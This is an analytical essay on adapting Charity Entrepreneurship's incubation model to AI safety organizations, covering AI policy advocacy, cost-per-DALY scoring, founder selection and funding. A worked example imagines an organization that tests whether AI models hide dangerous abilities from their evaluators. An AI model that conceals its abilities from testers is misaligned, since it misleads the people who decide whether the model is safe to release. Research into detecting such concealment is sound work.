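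Such a team would need at least one founder who already knows congressional staff and AI policy. It might also do better inside an existing organization. Kagel generally favours new ones, but she told Coefficient Giving that an established nonprofit can be better when a pilot depends mainly on influencing people who are hard to reach.

A useful first-year milestone would be a public draft of the bill that includes a change the team had already proposed in a dated document. If two later drafts include no such change and sponsors' staff have stopped asking for advice, the team should close. The team should also write down in advance what would make it oppose the bill, because founders who have spent a year gaining access may find it hard to admit that the bill has become worse than no bill.

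### When a weak law is worse than none

That danger is real because a federal law can remove protections as well as add them. A safety group complained that the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also have overridden a new California law that makes companies publish summaries of their training data.

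An invented example shows what the argument depends on. Suppose that a strong federal law would provide 10 units of safety a year, a weak one 3, and existing state laws 2. A weak law that replaces the state laws now provides 9 units over three years. Without it, the state laws provide 6, or the total is 22 if Congress passes a strong law after one year (2 + 10 + 10). The weak law is the better choice only if:

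9 > 6 + 16 × chance of a strong law after one year

The weak law is better only if that chance is below about 19%. If there were no state laws to lose, the threshold would be 45%. Two advocates can therefore agree about a bill's contents and still disagree about supporting it, because one expects Congress to do better next year. A weak law might also make a stronger one easier to pass later, which would favour accepting the compromise.

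Lead paint advocates rarely face this choice. Mexico's existing rule on lead in paint, for example, did not stop LEEP from helping the health ministry draft a revision that would match the recommended limit of 90 ppm.

People who favour engagement can point to how the House bill changed. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI policy nonprofit, had concerns about the June draft but, in a statement on Capitol Releases, called the FRONTIER Act "the strongest ai safety proposal to date". Purser praised its stronger auditing rules and narrower limits on state laws, and said they followed "substantial engagement and feedback". This suggests lawmakers were willing to listen to technical advice. It doesn't show how much AVERI contributed, since many groups had objected to the first version. Even an earlier proposal from AVERI that matched the final wording would be only partial evidence, because several groups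 may have asked for the same thing.

### Young nonprofits and what they have to show

The Vista Institute for AI Policy is probably the only lasting organization to come out of Rethink Priorities' incubation work. Its path was fairly close to CE's, from a researched idea to a small pilot and then a large grant. But Vista prepares people for policy careers, so to show that it had changed any policy, it would have to follow its students for years and compare them with similar people it turned away.

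Pour Demain, a European think tank that advises on AI policy, has a personal link to AIM but did not come out of CE. Its co-founder and managing director, Patrick Stadler, is an AIM trustee and earlier co-founded New Incentives, a charity that encourages vaccination in Nigeria. (AIM's own staff have moved into AI too. Charity Entrepreneurship lists Ezra Hausdorff, who helps its charities grow, as the founder of the Heron AI Security Initiative.)

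Pour Demain has tried something close to the first task in Switzerland. In summer 2022 it helped run a workshop where members of parliament, civil servants, researchers and business people discussed how the country should monitor AI. Reatch's *Monitoring artificial intelligence* sets out the resulting proposal. The next year Pour Demain published a study of AI in Swiss critical infrastructure, listed in Weblaw's *David Marti*. David Marti, who works on AI policy at Pour Demain, has also joined an OECD expert group on AI risk.

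These are real signs of access, but not changes in policy. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* expected drafts of Switzerland's non-binding AI measures only by the end of 2026, more than four years after the workshop. LEEP took about eight months to get its first policy change, in Malawi, though its task there was easier. It could then reuse the same paint test elsewhere. Pour Demain has worked on several subjects at the Swiss and European levels, so success on one helps only a little with the next.

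Access to AI policymaking can also be unequal. From September 2024, experts drafted a code of practice to help companies that make general-purpose AI models comply with the EU's AI Act. Nearly 400 organizations won approval to take part, but the companies also got separate workshops with the chairs, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. Google complained that the other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, argue that the Commission gave a few leading US companies privileged access near the end. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain said the process could be seen as a compromise, since the Act had not required the Commission to include civil society. A small think tank could therefore take part in writing rules for some of the world's largest companies, but outsiders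 would struggle to tell how it had changed the final code.

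## Which parts of the method suit technical AI safety research

A policy charity can at least point to a rule that a government adopted, but a team that studies whether AI systems hide things from their testers may have no such definite result to show. This difficulty is a large part of why CE has stayed out of AI safety. In Yanni's discussion thread in October 2023, a reader suggested that CE simply doubted the importance of AI safety. Savoie replied that his colleagues' reasons varied but clustered around "epistemic scepticism", and that his own view was similar. The phrase means roughly that people don't know enough about an unprecedented risk to tell which projects reduce it. The reader then asked whether Savoie thought AI safety was important, and the thread contains no answer.

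Two years later, in *AMA with Ambitious Impact's Co-founder & CEO Joey Savoie*, Savoie (2025) said he would never trade away "true" expected value, but that in practice people only have models of it. He distrusts those models when they diverge from other kinds of evidence, because he thinks uncertain effects tend to shrink towards zero as people learn more. Anyone who follows this rule will mark down almost every estimate of what AI safety research is worth. The position is consistent and doesn't require believing that AI is harmless. But the rule works best where better evidence eventually arrives, as it did for postpartum contraception, and evidence about a catastrophe that happens once or never may arrive too late to correct anyone's estimates.

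AIM doesn't seem to have changed its mind. Kagel told Coefficient Giving in July 2026 that AIM was looking into health systems, economic growth, mental health and family planning. For the second half of 2027, AIM plans to incubate charities for health systems, livelihoods and economic growth. None of the 20 forum posts it lists from August 2025 to August 2026 announces an AI safety programme.

### Savoie's warning to imitators

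People who wanted to copy CE wrote to Savoie often enough that he published a reply. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Tips for people considering starting new incubators* argues that most new incubators would not relieve the three real bottlenecks of mid-stage funding, founders and "multiplying effects".

Savoie's typical charity needs $150,000 in its first year and about $2 million over the next four. Ten charities would need $1.5 million in the first year and $20 million over the next four, if all of them survived. He thought the same donors fund both stages, and that they cover the seed grants mainly because those are small. If an incubator launches more charities without finding more mid-stage money, more charities will be waiting for the same funds.

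He guessed that fewer than 5% of people are suited to founding a nonprofit, and said that the best fifth of CE's founders generate most of its impact. He estimated that training 50 founders instead of 30 might raise the total impact by only about 20%, and that the additional charities would compete with the better ones for donors and staff. Even AIM expected to struggle to find founders for four new animal charity ideas that it had the capacity to launch, according to Williamson and Farestvedt (2025) in *Charity Entrepreneurship is bottlenecked by a lack of great animal founders*.

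Savoie uses "multiplying effects" to mean that a charity's strengths multiply rather than add, so a great team with a great idea can still fail in the wrong country. A charity that gets nine of ten key decisions right will often achieve little, and one with a 90% chance of getting each decision right will get all ten right only 35% of the time. He therefore advised incubators to launch a few excellent charities in a field they know well and support them for three years. He thought it would be better for 19 out of 20 people to start something more direct than an incubator.

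None of this is specific to health or animals. AI safety has its own version of each problem, although the money is changing quickly.

### Researching ideas in advance

Idea research is the hardest part of CE's method to apply to AI safety. CE compares interventions using trials and costs per DALY. Safety research produces papers, tests and software, and people in the field disagree about which of these make anyone safer. In his conversation with Chen, Habryka complained that many researchers think they are making progress when they raise a model's score on an alignment benchmark, a standard test of whether the model behaves as intended. He doesn't think the benchmarks track the real problem well enough.

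There is still a good case for researching ideas. Manifund's planning note *Founder In Residence* describes AI safety as full of ideas but bad at execution, while the LE Project's staff found almost no ideas that were ready to use. Both can be right if the field has hundreds of one-sentence ideas and few that anyone has developed. A researcher who spent weeks on one idea could find out who already works on it, who would use the result, and whether an AI company is likely to build the same thing anyway. The developed ideas could then go to founders who don't have one yet. LessWrong's *AI Safety and Entrepreneurship* lists Catalyze and Constellation's earlier incubator as programmes open to such founders.

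Some funders prefer to start with people. Deena Mousa, a programme officer at Coefficient Giving, wrote in a call for proposals that it was unclear how transformative AI might develop, so the funder was more interested in getting people to work on key parts of the problem than in funding research projects specified in advance. The call was about health and prosperity, but the same reasoning applies to safety, where a plan that took six months to research could be out of date by the time a founder picks it up.

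### One organization goes through the scoring

Suppose two founders want to build public tests for whether an AI model is hiding dangerous abilities from its evaluators. Their organization would cost $500,000 in its first year, including computing. CE's researchers would first write out the theory of change and grade the evidence for each step. The probabilities below are invented.

| Step | Probability | How to check it |
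|---|---|---|
| The tests work | 40% | Train small models to hide an ability and count how many the tests catch |
| A company or government evaluator uses them | 30% | Count the users |
| They find a real danger that everyone else would have missed | 10% | Hard to check, because nobody knows what others would have found |
| The company repairs the model or holds it back | 50% | Look at how companies have responded to earlier warnings |

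CE's approach works reasonably well for the first two steps. The founders could run a pilot in a few months, and a cautious incubator could refuse to fund a second year if the tests missed most of the hidden abilities.

Multiplying the four numbers gives a 0.6% chance that the organization removes a danger that would otherwise have remained. To get to DALYs, the researchers also need the chance that this danger would have caused a catastrophe. If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, and each would lose 30 years of healthy life, it would cost 240 billion DALYs. The result then depends almost entirely on the last probability:

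| Chance that the danger would have killed everyone | Expected DALYs averted | Cost per DALY |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 14.4 million | $0.03 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 144,000 | $3.47 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,440 | $347 |

AIM's usual threshold is around $100 per DALY, which the organization meets if the chance is above about 1 in 290,000. Anyone who takes the risk at all seriously will therefore approve it and most other proposals that have any chance of working, while anyone who thinks the risk is negligible will reject them all. Because the result depends mainly on the evaluator's views about AI, the threshold does little to separate good ideas from bad ones.

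No trial will settle those views soon. In *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan*, an interview recorded in October 2025, Cotra says experts disagree about AI's impact by a factor of 1,000. She has noticed that people's opinions about the risk depend strongly on how much they expect AI to speed up science and technology. An incubator's researchers would have such expectations too, and their scores would reflect them as much as anything they had learned about the organization.

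CE's researchers could drop the last probability and rank proposals by the others. But if one careful researcher halved all four guesses and another doubled them, their results would differ by a factor of 256, far more than the 3% margin by which kangaroo care passed AIM's bar.

The organization could also do harm. If its tests miss a hidden ability, the company may release the model with more confidence than it would have had without them. If the tests were as likely to cause a catastrophe in this way as to prevent an equally bad one, their expected benefit would be zero. Savoie thinks charities worry too much about causing harm, which he considers rare, and not enough about wasting money. Habryka takes nearly the opposite view of AI. He thinks anyone in that field who doesn't see a substantial chance that they are making things worse is probably very wrong. They may both be right, since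 each is describing the field he knows best.

The ranking works for proposals that share the same later steps. Suppose one team's tests catch 40% of the hidden abilities and a second team's catch 60% for the same money. If the two organizations are equally likely to find users and to be listened to, the second is 1.5 times as good, whatever anyone believes about extinction. An AI safety incubator would still have to choose a narrow problem by judgement, but it could then use something like CE's method to compare ways of solving it. AIM is trying something similar with its frontier problems for animals, and Snodin's suggestion of learning one area thoroughly is also close to this.

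### Choosing people when nobody agrees on results

Selection looks easier to copy, since test tasks and interviews can measure grit in any field. In the discussion under Savoie's advice to new incubators, CE reported a correlation of about 0.7 between its vetting and charities' outcomes two years later. That would explain about half of the variation between charities, which is very good for a selection process. But the figure comes from a few dozen charities at most, and CE presumably helped judge the outcomes.

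An AI safety incubator would have to find an outcome to predict, and the comments under Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* suggest that this would be hard. Kidd wrote that the bar at MATS had risen with every programme for four years. The acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in 2022 to 4.3% in 2025, while mentors' ratings and technical test scores had risen. A critic who had met many participants was sure that their median quality had fallen continuously, and said that half of a recent group couldn't really explain why AI might threaten human existence. Kidd thought this was incorrect, and saw the change as a shift from theory towards experiments. They were judging the same programme by different standards. The critic offered a related bet on how well several new organizations would turn out, which a small panel of trusted people would judge in five years. That is a sensible way to settle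 the disagreement, but an incubator has to choose its next cohort long before then.

CE's preference for entrepreneurs over academics probably doesn't carry over to research organizations, because it depends on having the research done in advance. In a research organization, somebody has to decide every week which experiment to run next and whether to believe the last one. Kidd observed that many successful AI safety founders, including Beth Barnes of METR, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo, work in research-heavy roles. He also thought that the sceptical, cautious people who worry most about AI tend to lack the temperament to raise money and launch companies. If so, few people will have both sets of qualities, and an incubator could pair founders who each have one.

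Ambitious Impact's specialist track tries something like this. In AI safety, the specialist would direct the research while the generalist raised money and hired people. This may work, but the generalist would need to know enough to notice if the research wasn't making progress.

### Eight weeks is a short time in research

CE's way of matching founders should help researchers in some of the ways it helps other people. Two people who spend a week planning a budget together learn whether they can argue productively, and the two splits at Coordinal suggest that AI safety founders need to find this out early.

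CE's short projects resemble the work of a young charity, but they are less good at showing whether two people can do research together. According to Habryka, a safety researcher publishes a report every six months to two years, so even the full eight-week programme may end before an experiment produces any results. Participants could instead spend a week trying to reproduce a published result and then extend it. This would be a fair test of their skill, but not of their ability to choose a worthwhile question.

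The lack of a shared short list of ideas is probably a bigger obstacle, and may explain why most of Catalyze's first organizations had only one founder. A researcher who has spent three years on one theory of how models represent their goals won't switch to hardware security just because they get along with a potential cofounder. A cohort working on a single problem might avoid this, but the incubator would have to recruit for that problem from the start.

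### What a seed grant can buy

Charity Entrepreneurship now offers founders in its animal programme $150,000 to $190,000. Whether that is enough for an AI safety organization depends on what the team needs. While Coordinal's founders were raising money, Mehta wrote that computing would be their main operating cost and would probably take all the money raised above their target. They raised $125,000, which did not last long. Redwood Research received more than $20 million in roughly its first two years.

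Much smaller sums have worked when the money bought one person's time. *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* describes a grant that paid for five weeks of a researcher's work on whether AI systems could be conscious, so he didn't have to apply for jobs. A year later he founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and assessed the welfare of one of Anthropic's models before its release. The page argues for this kind of grantmaking, so its examples are naturally successes. But this one shows that a good researcher may need a cohort, a proposal and a pitch less than a few weeks' pay from someone who knows the field.

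The founders CE incubates also benefit from its reputation. Savoie estimated in 2025 that about a third of CE's charities become leaders in their fields, compared with about a tenth of charities founded or incubated by others in the movement. He attributed part of the gap to CE's reputation, an advantage that a new AI incubator would lack.

CE's donors are also used to seeing a numerical estimate of impact in each proposal. Mehta wrote that one potential funder turned Coordinal down specifically because it gave no such estimate. As the scoring example suggests, any estimate would mostly have reflected Mehta's beliefs about AI. It would be better for funders to ask for a pilot result, such as the share of hidden abilities that a test detects.

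### When to stop

Closing weak projects quickly matters at least as much in AI safety as in global health, because a failing organization may be occupying some of the field's few senior researchers. But weak projects are harder to identify in AI safety. Kagel's distinction between a bad idea and bad execution depends on seeing the final outcome, or something near it. The Maternal Health Initiative could look at studies that counted pregnancies, but a safety team can't count catastrophes that didn't happen. A research group whose experiment fails can also always say, often correctly, that it learned something and should try another.

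Revenue is one possible substitute. *Don't default to nonprofit* (Carol N and Austin, 2026), which Chen co-wrote, argues that an organization funded by donations may wait 3 to 12 months between funding decisions, while one that sells a product hears from its customers within days. Apollo and Elicit, which makes AI research tools, both began as nonprofits and later spun off companies because companies can grow faster. Ben Stewart of Longview, which advises large donors, replied that profit is a weak proxy for doing good, because large, powerful organizations can pay the most and usually aren't the ones that need help. He also doubted that founders can pursue two such demanding goals at once.

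Stewart's point is especially strong for research. *Don't default to nonprofit* itself says that research for publication and watchdogs over AI companies may be better as nonprofits. The imaginary testing organization would do both kinds of work. As a business, its best customers would be the companies whose models it tests, and they might readily buy a test that never finds a problem.

Such an organization could still decide before it starts what would make it close. It might agree to stop after 18 months if its tests caught fewer than half of the hidden abilities an outside group had planted, or if nobody outside the organization was using the tests. Passing this check wouldn't prove that the work was valuable, but the check would catch some failures, which is about as much as CE's early benchmarks do.

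### Habryka's objection

Habryka told Chen that he had advised perhaps two dozen people not to start an incubator, usually because they wanted to help others do work in which they had never produced anything valuable themselves. He gave the example of a Future of Life Institute fellowship for building AI tools that help people reason, which he said came from people who had never built such tools. He thought Y Combinator succeeded because founders ran it. He was slightly less worried about inexperienced funders, since they can take advice on a yes-or-no decision and have less influence on how an organization works.

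Savoie also looks for a track record, but in founding projects, whereas Habryka wants people who have done good work in the field itself. Savoie first asks would-be incubators how many successful projects they have founded, and he points out that CE's team had been involved with three charities that GiveWell supported. CE would often not meet Habryka's standard. For example, it had no record in lead paint or shrimp farming before it launched LEEP and the Shrimp Welfare Project, two of its best-known charities.

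CE could do this because it had other ways to tell good work from bad. It could read trials, consult settled science and wait for GiveWell's opinion, and LEEP could have paint tested in a laboratory. AI safety has fewer such checks, so an incubator has to rely more on its staff's judgement, and past work is some of the best evidence of good judgement. The objection is therefore much stronger in AI safety than in most of CE's fields.

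Chen mostly agreed with Habryka. He said that newcomers who hear about the coming money should start organizations or projects instead of trying to direct the money, because the field will lack good projects. He could also defend his own incubator by Habryka's standard, since he had helped build Manifold, a prediction market, and Manifund, both of which Habryka admired. In July, Chen applied the same test to Coefficient Giving, asking whether the people leading its new incubation work had founded successful organizations. Chen's reply to Habryka supports a software incubator run by people who have built software, but it gives little support to a research incubator run by generalists.

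A research incubator that lacks the judgement to evaluate research could try relying on established researchers. MATS does this by having them mentor its participants, and its alumni founded Apollo. But staff still choose the mentors, and that choice raises the same disagreement about what good work is. One of Kidd's critics complained that MATS had dropped nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems.

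### How the established organizations began

METR, Redwood and Apollo all began without an incubator, and each started with a researcher who already had a view of the problem. METR, which tests what AI models can do on their own, started as a team inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and became independent in 2023. Redwood, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they can't be trusted, had unusually large grants from early on. Apollo began in 2023, and Rethink Priorities handled its administration as fiscal sponsor.

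This fits Habryka's view better than CE's. A critic commenting on Kidd's post argued that the best organizations came from people who wrote a lot and developed a good model of the problem while running them, but admitted that even this predicts success poorly. We can't tell from three successes how many researchers with the same qualities tried to found an organization and failed.

The three also can't show that incubators are useless, because hardly any existed for AI safety when they began. Kidd thinks the incubators arrived late. He doubts he could easily have made the connections he needed to expand MATS without a workshop he attended in the winter of 2021–22. He also credits Halcyon Futures with helping to launch Transluce, Goodfire and AVERI, among others. Transluce and Goodfire both study what happens inside AI models, so Halcyon may be the best counterexample to Manifund's claim that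 no AI safety incubator has succeeded. Judging that would require knowing how Halcyon helped and whether the founders would have gone ahead anyway.

METR's route of starting inside an existing organization deserves more attention from people who want to copy CE. A team that starts this way has supervisors, compute and a payroll on its first day, and the host can see a year or two of its research before deciding whether it should be independent. The host will probably pick ideas close to its own, so this route is less likely to produce anything unusual.

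### Cheap code, new donors and short forecasts

AI agents now do much of the programming that once took up a young organization's first year. *Surplus* (Austin, 2026), Chen's announcement of his incubator, argues that founders still need help because AI models are poor at product taste, visual design, distribution and sales. An incubator also gives them peers and a deadline. Habryka doesn't believe the old joke that people who only have ideas will take over Silicon Valley once machines write the code, because somebody still has to talk to users and work through many versions.

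When AI writes the code, a small research team can run more experiments, so more of its budget will go on computing and less on engineers. A technical co-founder also becomes less essential, and good judgement about what to study becomes more important. CE's selection tests might adapt well, since applicants could now use AI to carry out a small study in a few days and then explain what they make of the results.

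Money may become the smallest of Savoie's three bottlenecks. In July 2026, Carol N and Austin wrote that a wave of funding was coming from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Many Anthropic employees plan to donate some of their wealth, and Chen had heard a guess that donations might total $100 million in 2026 and $10 billion in 2027. Habryka found $10 billion plausible, though he expected much of the money to sit in bank accounts at first.

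$10 billion would cover the first five years of more than 4,000 organizations with the budgets Savoie describes, or more than 400 that cost ten times as much. AI safety has far too few proven founders for that. Money on this scale would make Savoie's other two bottlenecks more important and help mediocre organizations survive for years.

Somebody would also have to choose among the proposals. Chen doubts that the number of trusted grantmakers can grow a hundredfold, and says funders already play "funder chicken", each waiting for another to pay, which had delayed funding for Surplus itself. Stewart is more optimistic, and thinks the next few years may be the easiest time ever to found an ambitious nonprofit. Habryka was planning a funding round in which experts would rank applications and donors would see what another million dollars would fund before they committed. CE's seed network solves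 a similar problem on a small scale by giving about 30 busy donors a short list they can trust. An AI safety incubator that earned such trust could be very useful to new donors, even if its training added little. But the imaginary testing organization would have to think carefully before accepting money from people who own shares in a company whose models it tests.

CE's timetable may be the hardest part of its method to keep. In AIM's next animal round, applications closed in September 2026 and seed funding starts in July 2027, so the charities won't have a year of results before mid-2028. The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, depicts AI overtaking the best human AI researchers during 2027. If that forecast is right, an AI safety incubator that copied AIM's schedule would make its first seed grants at about the time AI could do much of its founders' work.

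Surplus planned only four months between opening applications and its demo day, but it saved time by having founders come up with their own ideas. Existing organizations could move even faster by starting new teams themselves. If the forecast is wrong, founders who rushed will have chosen worse problems and partners than they needed to, and will be stuck with them for years.

An incubator can partly protect itself by choosing projects that become more useful as AI improves. Cotra wants society to plan to redirect AI labour towards the problems AI creates. A young organization could use that labour straight away if it had good questions, reliable ways of checking the answers and money for computing. It would probably struggle to do so if its main asset were a clever piece of software, as Coordinal found.
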